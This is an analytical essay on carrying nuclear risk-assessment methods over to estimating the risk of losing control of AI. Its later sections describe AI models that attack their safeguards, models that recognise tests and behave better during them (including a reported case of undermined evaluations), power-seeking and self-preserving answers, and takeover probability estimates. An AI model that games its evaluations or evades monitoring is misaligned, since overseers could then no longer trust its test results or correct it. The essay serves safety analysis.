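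Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Plants filed about 4,100 reports a year in 1980 and 1981 and 165 in 2024, but the reporting requirements changed between those dates, so the drop does not show that plants became 25 times safer. Analysts also miss some precursors in the reports they receive. Minarick told the NRC commissioners that he and Kukielka had rechecked a 10% sample and concluded that they had caught about 83% of the precursors.

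Analysts also need to know how many years of operation the reports cover. Reactors are large, few and licensed, so their operating time is easy to add up. The events and the years must come from the same plants, a condition that INPO's 1,500 reactor-years did not meet. Without the years, analysts could still rank near misses but could not calculate their rate.

Finally, they need a model of the remaining barriers. Minarick and Kukielka used standard trees for whole classes of reactor, and the owner of the small La Crosse plant in Wisconsin found that they had misunderstood the plant's cooling systems. When Oak Ridge corrected the description of those barriers, the conditional probability of one event fell from 1.8% to about 0.01%, although the reported facts were the same. The NRC now has a separate model for each plant and sends every precursor analysis to the owner for a 30-day review.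 An analyst scoring an AI incident would likewise have to know which safeguards remained and how often each one fails.

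## NUREG-1150 and the reform of nuclear risk assessment

In the 1980s the NRC commissioned a successor to the Reactor Safety Study, partly to answer the criticism that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainty. The final summary, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covers five American plants. Engineers usually call it NUREG-1150, after its report number.

### Five plants, five models

Rasmussen's team had generalised from two plants, but the NRC warned readers not to extend NUREG-1150's results to any plant outside the five it covered. The team for each plant visited the site, worked from the plant's drawings, procedures and maintenance records, and described the plant as it stood in about March 1988.

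The risk at each plant depended on details that a model of an average plant would have missed. According to the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the report that compares the five plants, good maintenance at Peach Bottom had made the emergency diesel generators about ten times as reliable as average. Surry's owner had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that one could use the other's pumps and water, which cut the estimated core damage frequency from internal failures about threefold. At Zion, near Chicago, redundant pumps and valves sent their cooling water through a single shared pipe. Losing that water would make the seals on the main coolant pumps leak and would also disable the pumps meant to replace the leaking water.

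This reform is the hardest to apply to AI because developers replace their models so often. The description of each plant was 33 months old when the final report came out, which is tolerable for a plant that runs for forty years. An AI developer could at most keep an up-to-date tree of its safeguards and recalculate whenever it gave the model new tools or permissions.

### A first draft that reviewers rejected

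The NRC published the first draft of NUREG-1150 in February 1987 and received 55 sets of comments, totaling about 800 pages. Three committees also reviewed it, two for the NRC and one for the American Nuclear Society. The analysts changed so much in response that the Society's committee later called the first draft obsolete, and the NRC agreed that nobody should use its results.

The second version, of June 1989, was also a draft. A committee under Herbert Kouts spent about a year reviewing it while the American Nuclear Society continued its own review. Both groups recommended publication without major reanalysis. The NRC made modest changes and printed a summary of the main criticisms with its replies. This was an improvement on how Rasmussen's team had treated its critics.

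An AI developer could copy this practice without accident data, but it would have to give outsiders enough access to find mistakes and be willing to discard its own results. The obstacle is time, since the process took almost four years for NUREG-1150. Reviewers could examine a developer's method and safeguards thoroughly once and then check only what changes with each new model, though a more capable model may change more of the analysis than the developer expects.

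### How the panels produced a probability

Nobody had melted a full-sized reactor core to see what happened, so many inputs still depended on judgement. The NRC turned to *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Seven panels of three to ten experts considered 28 questions, such as how large a leak would follow if the coolant pumps' seals lost their cooling. Karl Fleming, who had devised the beta factor, and Robert Budnitz of the Lewis committee both took part. The procedure had nine steps:

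1. **Choosing the questions.** The analysts picked inputs that were very uncertain, important to the total risk and not settled by accepted data. The panels could add or drop questions.
2. **Choosing the experts.** The NRC wanted people with recognised expertise, and it drew them from industry, universities, its own staff and its contractors so that their perspectives would differ.
3. **Training.** Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts to express their beliefs as probability distributions and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers.
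4. **Presenting the evidence.** The analysts defined each question, supplied data and suggested ways to split it into smaller questions. Outside researchers and plant representatives could also present their views, which often took several days.
5. **Independent work.** The experts had between one and four months to look for more evidence and do their own calculations.
6. **Discussion.** Each expert explained his or her method to the panel. They did not discuss their actual probabilities, because people tend to move towards the view of the group.
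7. **Private interviews.** An interviewer trained in elicitation and an analyst who knew the subject questioned the experts, nearly always one at a time, and recorded their probabilities and reasons.
8. **Combining the answers.** The analysts averaged the experts' distributions, giving each expert equal weight.
9. **Checking.** Each expert reviewed the written record of his or her own judgement.

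The eighth step can affect the result substantially. Suppose three experts put the chance that a seal fails at 1%, 10% and 70%. The equal-weight average is 27%, most of which comes from the third expert. A geometric mean, as in the square-root rule of 1975, would give 9%. Neither method is obviously correct, but the NRC's analysts at least kept the spread of opinion in the calculation.

An AI developer could follow most of these steps now. When it calls a failure "unlikely" in a safety report, it could record who made that judgment, what evidence they used and what range they gave. But the nuclear panels had experiments and detailed computer simulations to interpret. Specialists who applied the same nine steps to an AI model's intentions would have far less evidence, and careful interviews can't make up for that.

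### Surry's risk as a range

The analysts gave the most important uncertain inputs a probability distribution instead of a single best estimate. They combined the distributions by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each one into slices of equal probability and draws one value from every slice. With 200 slices, the highest 0.5% of each input's distribution is sampled exactly once in 200 runs. Ordinary random sampling would miss it 37% of the time.

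The NRC's *Summary of Plant Results* gives the outcome for Surry. "Internal" failures include equipment faults, operator errors and, by convention, the loss of grid power. The analysts calculated the earthquake risk twice, using two different studies of how often the ground at Surry would shake.

| Cause of core damage at Surry | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
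| Internal failures | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 13 |
| Fires | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Earthquakes (Livermore study) | 0.04 | 1.5 | 12 | 44 |
| Earthquakes (industry study) | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 |

*Core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years.*

The Lewis committee had complained that Rasmussen's team had not treated fires and earthquakes properly, and these results support that complaint. Fires added about a quarter to the mean risk from internal failures. Earthquakes added more than half as much risk as internal failures using one study's figures, and three times as much using the other's. The worst fires would start in a room of electrical switchgear, where one fire could make the pump seals leak and cut off the pumps that would replace the lost water. Core damage could follow without any further equipment failure, unless the staff brought in water from the other reactor.

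The median estimate for internal failures was about half the Reactor Safety Study's point estimate for Surry. The NRC now estimated that small leaks start ten times as often, because earlier analysts had overlooked the pump seals, but the connections added between the two reactors lowered the overall estimate by more than the leaks raised it.

The range for internal failures deserves some suspicion. Despite the work on uncertainty, it was slightly narrower than the 1975 range, which the Lewis committee had called too narrow. Its upper end was 19 times its lower end, whereas the 1975 error factor of 5 either way implied a ratio of 25. More than a decade of extra operating data may justify the narrower range. But it still left out sabotage, errors of commission like those at Three Mile Island, and differences in how seriously managers took safety. The analysts had also studied only accidents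 that began at full power.

Because of such omissions, the Kouts committee distrusted very small results. The NRC printed the committee's warning beneath the charts, telling readers to treat any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution because events outside the model might matter more than those inside it. The warning applied to the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, which had a median frequency of about one in a million.

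A developer can state a range and adopt a floor like this without any accident data. The floor for AI should be much higher than one in 100,000, since reactor analysts had a far better list of what could go wrong than AI developers do.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The two earthquake estimates for Surry used the same plant model and equipment failure rates, yet their means differ almost fivefold. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, divided the region into fairly coarse earthquake zones and allowed for much uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, drew finer zones and allowed for very little of that uncertainty. Both teams questioned panels of experts using formal methods, and the NRC considered both results valid.

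The Livermore result is also heavily skewed. Its mean is eight times its median, and its 95th percentile is more than a thousand times its 5th, so the NRC advised readers to look at the whole distribution.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute then asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Budnitz, to work out how such studies should handle disagreement. Its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, attributed many of the difficulties to procedure rather than to earthquake science. Livermore's estimates had meanwhile come down towards the industry's after it questioned its experts again, which supports that diagnosis.

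The SSHAC procedure separates the role of *proponent*, who argues for one theory, from that of *evaluator*, who weighs all the theories. The evaluators question the proponents about the data at workshops, then build a probability distribution meant to cover what the informed technical community as a whole would believe. An *integrator* takes responsibility for the result and need not give every expert equal weight. Reviewers watch the process from the beginning so they can object before the work is finished. The committee defined four levels of effort, from one analyst who reads the literature and consults colleagues to a full panel of evaluators led by a facilitator.

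This procedure would suit AI, where specialists disagree about theory as well as about numbers. Someone who believes that training produces deceptive models would have to answer questions from doubters, and the final range would have to reflect both views, though it would not show which is right. The integrator also has considerable power. If a developer appointed its own employee to the role, it would invite the same kind of suspicion that the Reactor Safety Study drew because of the AEC staff's role in it.

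### Scoring the experts

NUREG-1150's experts answered almanac questions for practice, but the analysts did not use the scores. They weighted everyone equally because several earlier studies had found that this simple method worked best. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed instead that analysts first ask each expert about quantities in the expert's own field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn, and then give more weight to the experts who do well.

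For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and about half will fall on each side of the median. If five of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 sets of ten. Cooke's method turns such results into a score for statistical accuracy. It multiplies this by a score for informativeness, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ranges, and it can drop the least accurate experts.

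*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts. For about seven in ten of the experts, a standard statistical test would reject the claim that they were well calibrated. Combining experts' judgments helped a good deal, and weighting them by performance usually worked better than weighting them equally, even on questions not used to set the weights. *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (Clemen, 2008) had found no clear advantage for performance weighting in an earlier and smaller set of studies, so the case for it is good but not settled. The poor calibration of individual experts is harder to dispute, so nobody should take a single specialist's 90% range at face value.

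Test questions for AI specialists are easy to write. Specialists could forecast how often a developer's next model will break a stated rule in a stated test, and the answer would arrive within months. The results would expose the most overconfident forecasters but reveal little about how well specialists judge rare disasters. By the 3/*T* rule, checking that events an expert rates at one in 10,000 are that rare would take about 30,000 resolved forecasts in which none of the events happened. The forecasts would also have to concern events that resemble the disaster, and nobody knows which ones do.

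### Deciding with a number that might be wrong

By the mid-1990s, nearly every American plant owner had told the NRC that it would produce its own risk assessment. The NRC then had to decide how much authority to give these assessments. Bartel recounts that the NRC's August 1995 policy statement called for using probabilistic risk assessment more widely in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the traditional engineering rules. The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998.

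The guide describes how an owner can use a risk assessment to justify a change to its plant. The current version, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), lists five principles the change must satisfy. It must comply with existing rules unless the owner requests an explicit exemption, preserve defence in depth, and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects afterwards.

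The meaning of "small" depends on the change in core damage frequency:

| Estimated increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Generally considers it, even without an estimate of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally does not consider it |

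Suppose an owner wants more time each year to repair an emergency generator, and the plant's core damage frequency is higher by 16 in 100,000 per year while the generator is out of service. One extra day a year adds 0.4 in a million, which falls in the first row. Seven extra days add about 3 in a million, so the plant's total core damage frequency also matters. At Surry, whether the total was under the limit depended on the choice of earthquake study. The plant's 1990 mean figures for internal failures, fires and earthquakes add up to 7.6 in 100,000 with the industry's study, which is under the limit, but to 17 in 100,000 with Livermore's, which is over it. Using differences makes decisions less sensitive to doubtful totals, but decisions about anything beyond a very small change still depend on them.

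The NRC calls its approach *risk-informed* because the calculated risk is only one consideration, and a proposal that meets the risk limit can still fail on another principle. Under a *risk-based* rule, the comparison with the limit would settle the decision. The most important of the other principles is *defence in depth*, which means having successive layers of protection: a plant that withstands hazards, systems that prevent core damage, a building that contains radioactive material, and arrangements to shelter or evacuate the public. The NRC values these layers partly because they may work against failures that are missing from the risk assessment because nobody foresaw them. Even if an owner calculated that the core would almost never melt, the plant would still need its containment building.

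Under two of the guide's more detailed rules, an owner should not rely too heavily on procedures and inspections to compensate for weaker equipment, and should not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones such as earthquakes. The second rule makes sense because estimates for rare events are the least certain, and an owner could otherwise use a doubtful reduction in risk to justify a real increase.

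The 1995 policy also encouraged owners to use risk assessment to remove unnecessary requirements, which gave them a financial reason to produce low risk estimates. In response, the NRC expected owners to look for requirements to tighten as well as ones to relax. AI companies would have an even stronger incentive to produce low estimates, since these might let them release a model sooner.

The risk-informed approach applies to AI better than any of the numbers do. A developer could require that every powerful model have restricted access, independent monitoring and a tested means of shutdown, whatever its estimated risk. The developer could then use risk estimates to choose between versions of those safeguards. Comparing options takes less data than estimating absolute risk, but only if the options do not change the parts of the system they share. A longer repair time for a generator does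 not change how the reactor behaves, but giving an AI agent access to a company's servers might change what the agent tries to do. The developer would then need evidence of how the agent behaves with that access.

### A standard for the model

When a regulator relies on a risk assessment, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society wrote a standard for what an assessment must include, such as a systematic search for initiating events and a treatment of dependent failures. The standard leaves the choice of method largely to the analyst. A peer review team, whose members must not have worked on the assessment, checks it against the requirements and records where it falls short. The plant owner then has to resolve the findings that matter for its request to the regulator. Since 2004, the NRC has explained in Regulatory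 Guide 1.200 how owners can use the standard and the peer review to show that an assessment is acceptable.

The review catches poor documentation, missing dependencies and data from the wrong kind of plant. It is less likely to catch mistakes that the whole profession makes. The reviewers usually come from other plant owners and their contractors, and they check the analysis against a standard that people like them wrote. If nobody in the field had thought of leaking pump seals, a plant could have passed a review without considering them.

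An AI standard could already require a developer to define its top event, label each input as measured or judged, and show how it treated dependence between safeguards, all of which outside reviewers could check. A standard for the probabilities themselves would be premature, because there is no good practice yet for it to describe. The nuclear industry has a milder form of the same problem. The established version of its standard covers light-water reactors, which have thousands of reactor-years of operating experience. For other designs, the NRC issued separate guidance for trial use in March 2022. The trial period ended in May 2024, and the agency has since reissued the guidance with minimal changes, still for trial use, while its staff work on the open questions.

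## Software faults and deliberate attack

Probabilistic risk assessment works best on components such as pumps, which fail at fairly steady rates regardless of anyone's intentions. Software faults and deliberate attacks don't occur at such steady rates, and risk analysts were struggling with both decades before anyone tried to estimate the risk of losing control of AI. An AI model is software, and a misaligned one might also behave like an attacker, so analysts may face both problems in the same system.

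### Why software fails without wearing out

Software does not wear out as a pump's bearings do. As Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a program's faults are there from the beginning. In one sense it has no failure rate, since it is either correct or incorrect. It seems to fail at random because its inputs vary and only some of them reach a fault. The failure rate we observe therefore depends on both the program and how people use it. A navigation program that makes an error at the equator might never fail on flights within Norway but fail daily on flights over Kenya.

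Adding an identical backup doesn't protect against software faults as it does against wear in a pump, because two copies of a program fail on the same input. Safety margins are also less reliable for software. A beam that holds 50 tonnes will hold 40, but a program that handles the inputs 40 and 50 correctly may still fail at 45. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute much of the difficulty of validating software to this lack of continuity. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults would together produce an error about every five years.

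### Three million trials for one in a million

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so:

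p ≈ 3/n

This is the 3/*T* rule from the first section, with trials in place of years. A thousand trials without a failure put the bound at 3 in 1,000, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million such trials. If the program fails once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Repairing the fault does not bring the bound back down to 3/*n*, because the repair may have introduced another fault.

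Butler and Finelli applied this sort of reasoning to aircraft, where the usual target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a program that just met the target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that average to 114 years.

The limit is much looser for software that is rarely used and quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could meet the same target after about 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that a reliability figure is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

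AI developers can run many trials. If a task takes an agent an hour, 10,000 copies of the agent could finish three million tasks in under two weeks. But a person or program has to judge whether each task went wrong, and missing one failure in ten weakens the bound. The tasks also have to represent real use, which is harder to achieve.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much other evidence could make up for a short test. They calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who believes after that test that the program will probably last a million hours must have more or less believed it beforehand.

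A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose first six models caused no trouble would still have a one in eight chance of trouble with the seventh. Littlewood and Strigini thought this formula optimistic, because it treats each new product as similar to the last. A more capable AI model may not be similar to its predecessors.

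### Programs that separate teams write

If engineers can't test one program thoroughly enough, they can use *N-version programming*, in which, for example, three teams each write a version from the same specification and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs.

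But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Independence would imply a joint failure about three times in 100 million hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal none, and engineers who assumed independence would publish an estimate of the joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

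Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then went through a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs.

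In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the programmers had made the same geometry mistake. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, they checked for only one of the two angles that would show it. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting among programs was useless, and they warned that their result came from a single problem. Other researchers' experiments have since confirmed the result.

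Programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 runs, so an analyst who assumed independent failures would expect two programs to fail together once in a million runs. They actually fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, or once in 10,000 runs.

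In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs shared one error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models failed on exactly the same inputs.

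Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the technique is useful, but much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so the improvement over them was modest. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs share. If the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

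This experiment is a closer analogy to AI safeguards than the beta factors from pump records, though its subject was geometry. It suggests that a developer who buys monitors from several companies should expect some benefit, but much less than if the monitors failed independently.

### What nuclear assessors do about digital controls

Nuclear regulators have mostly avoided relying on very small failure probabilities for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, by 1993 British guidelines did not let an assessor assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety system. Civil aviation authorities instead required good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors, because they did not trust any method of estimating them.

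Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writes that the nuclear industry remains sceptical of digital systems for emergency shutdown, where engineers traditionally rely on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods. Bye sees more room for AI in ordinary process control. A learned controller that only adjusts the level of a tank has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and a conventional safety system can take over if it fails. The safety claim then rests on the conventional system. On language models in the control loop, Bye notes that an AI engineer might be pleased with 94% accuracy, while nuclear control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

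Some assessors do calculate software failure probabilities. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, start with the mistakes developers might make at each stage and the reviews that might catch them. They also look for causes that could disable several digital systems together. Their published results are demonstrations based on limited design and test information, and do not describe any real plant's controls.

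A regulator could easily copy the British limit by assuming a minimum failure probability for any safeguard that consists of an AI model, whatever the developer's tests suggested. Developers would then have to put more effort into other kinds of safeguards, such as restricted access, and would gain nothing from exaggerating the reliability of a single monitor.

### When the hazard can choose

Suppose a building has ten doors, nine of which stop an intruder 99% of the time and one of which does so only half the time. Someone who tries a door at random gets in about 6% of the time. A burglar who has studied the building picks the weakest door and gets in half the time. Strengthening any of the other nine would slightly lower the average an analyst might calculate, but it wouldn't change this burglar's chance of getting in.

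A fault tree assigns each barrier a failure probability that does not depend on who or what is testing it. This is reasonable for a storm, but an attacker looks for the weakest barrier and will look again after the defender has repaired it.

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies set priorities for protecting infrastructure with a formula that multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008) criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, partly because the three factors are often correlated. Suppose a gate is unguarded one night in ten and attacks come one night in a hundred. The formula gives one successful attack every 1,000 nights, but if the attackers watch the gate and come only when the guard is away, they succeed once every 100 nights. Such correlations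 can even reverse the ranking of sites by risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further and argued that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. This happens if attackers avoid whatever the defender's experts rank as most likely. Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack on port A would succeed 30% of the time and an attack on port B 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut those deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each of the two. A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and puts all the protection there. But if the attackers can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, and switch to A when it would not, protecting B alone saves an expected 540,000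 lives and protecting both saves 576,000.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the formula in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They accepted that terrorists adapt and suggested adding tools from game theory, but argued that every probability, whether about a terrorist or a pump, is conditional on what the analyst knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already take the terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have.

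Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can always state a degree of belief about an attack. Brown and Cox are more convincing on how to use that belief, because acting on a reasonable belief can make it wrong. Cox favoured two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least harm. Where the attacker's knowledge is uncertain, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Both methods require some idea of what the attacker wants and can do, but neither requires a fixed probability of attack.

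### A specified threat in place of a frequency

The NRC regulates reactor security without estimating how often attacks will occur. The Reactor Safety Study and NUREG-1150 both left sabotage out of their risk estimates, and nobody has since produced a record of attacks on reactors from which to calculate a rate. The NRC gives plant owners a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers they must be able to defeat, including their weapons, training and possible help from an insider. Mock attacks test whether the guards and barriers can stop them.

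This approach replaces an unanswerable question with a testable one. However, it does not estimate total risk, and someone still has to decide how strong to assume the attackers are. If real attackers are stronger than assumed, they may still succeed against a plant that passed every exercise.

An AI developer could treat a misaligned model in the same way. It would assume that the model is trying to get past its safeguards, specify what the model knows and which tools it has, and ask a red team (people who play the attacker) to act as the model. The result is the probability that the safeguards fail *given* that the model tries to defeat them. If the safeguards stop 297 of 300 serious attempts, the developer can estimate a failure rate of about 1% per attempt without settling whether the model is misaligned. To turn this into an absolute risk, the developer would have to multiply it by the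 probability that the model tries, for which there is no good evidence. Setting that probability to 1 gives an upper bound, provided that the red team is at least as capable as the model, a condition that may be the first to fail for the most advanced models.

### Trials that a model can recognise

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. With conventional software, this assumption fails only by accident, when testers choose the wrong inputs. An AI model might break it by detecting that it is being tested and behaving better than it otherwise would. Researchers call the ability to detect tests *evaluation awareness*.

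As described in the first section, Claude 4.6's comments about being tested undermined Apollo Research's evaluations. Counting such comments probably underestimates how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

Recognition does no harm by itself, because a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use still gives valid results. But the tests alone cannot show that a model is of this kind. To be safe, an analyst should count only the trials that the model took for real use. If those are a fraction *u* of the total, the bound becomes:

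p ≈ 3/(u × n)

Suppose a model passes three million trials but mistakes only 1% of them for real use. The developer then has 30,000 informative trials, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use. The developer does not know *u* with any confidence either, so it should report the bound for several values of *u*.

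More testing of the same kind can't fix this. Records of real use can help, because the developer wants to know how the model behaves in real use. But those records are available only after release, which is too late for the worst outcomes.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a bad behaviour, whereas ordinary testing records only whether it did. The estimate comes either from asking the same query many times or from calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer. A query that has never produced the behaviour can still have a measurable chance of doing so.

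They then looked at how the riskiest query gets worse as the sample grows. Over a large enough sample, the logarithm of its probability tends to shrink by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. In this invented example, the logarithm halves each time:

| Queries in the sample | Chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 9 million |
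| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 7 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, yet the trend predicts trouble at 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from short records.

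Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

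Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. For the riskiest instructions, the forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had yet made the bad answer the more likely one. A model's choice between two written answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent with real tools.

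These forecasts partly escape the 3/*n* limit. After 1,000 clean trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 300 failures in the next 100,000, with no assumption about how risk varies between queries. The forecasts are much more precise because they rely on the trend continuing. Jones and colleagues checked this only for samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, while going from thousands of queries to billions is a millionfold increase.

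They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the people asking do not adapt to the model's answers. Real attackers adapt, as those described by Brown and Cox did. And a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would produce a smooth, reassuring trend that stops holding at release. The method is therefore best suited to familiar kinds of misuse, where a developer can draw test queries from records of real use. For deliberate deception by the model, it has the same weakness as the tests it extrapolates from.

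## Expert estimates of AI takeover and a 2026 fault tree built from them

Analysts have relied on expert opinion to estimate how likely a model is to attack its safeguards and how likely people are to build and release one that would, because a red team cannot measure these probabilities.

In June 2026 a preprint combined several such opinions in a fault tree. It estimated a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The upper bound is only 1.3 times the lower bound. The same ratio was 19 for the estimated risk of core damage from internal failures at Surry, a nuclear plant that engineers had studied for fifteen years.

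### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known attempt to break such an opinion into parts. Writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would serve them. He asked how likely such systems were, by 2070, to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument has six steps, and he gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps are true.

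Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own figures, and twelve sets are public. The table shows three, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad. The last column comes from a group of *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-range forecasts, who did the same exercise in 2023.

| Step, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
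|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
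| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The multiplication looks like one path through an event tree, but there is no record of past failures to support the probability given to any of the six steps. Splitting the question into steps did show where people disagree. Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, and most of that gap comes from two steps, the difficulty of building safe systems and the move from damage to disempowerment.

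Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and explained how multiplying the steps' probabilities can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Catastrophe might also come by a route that skips a step, so the product is a lower bound. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

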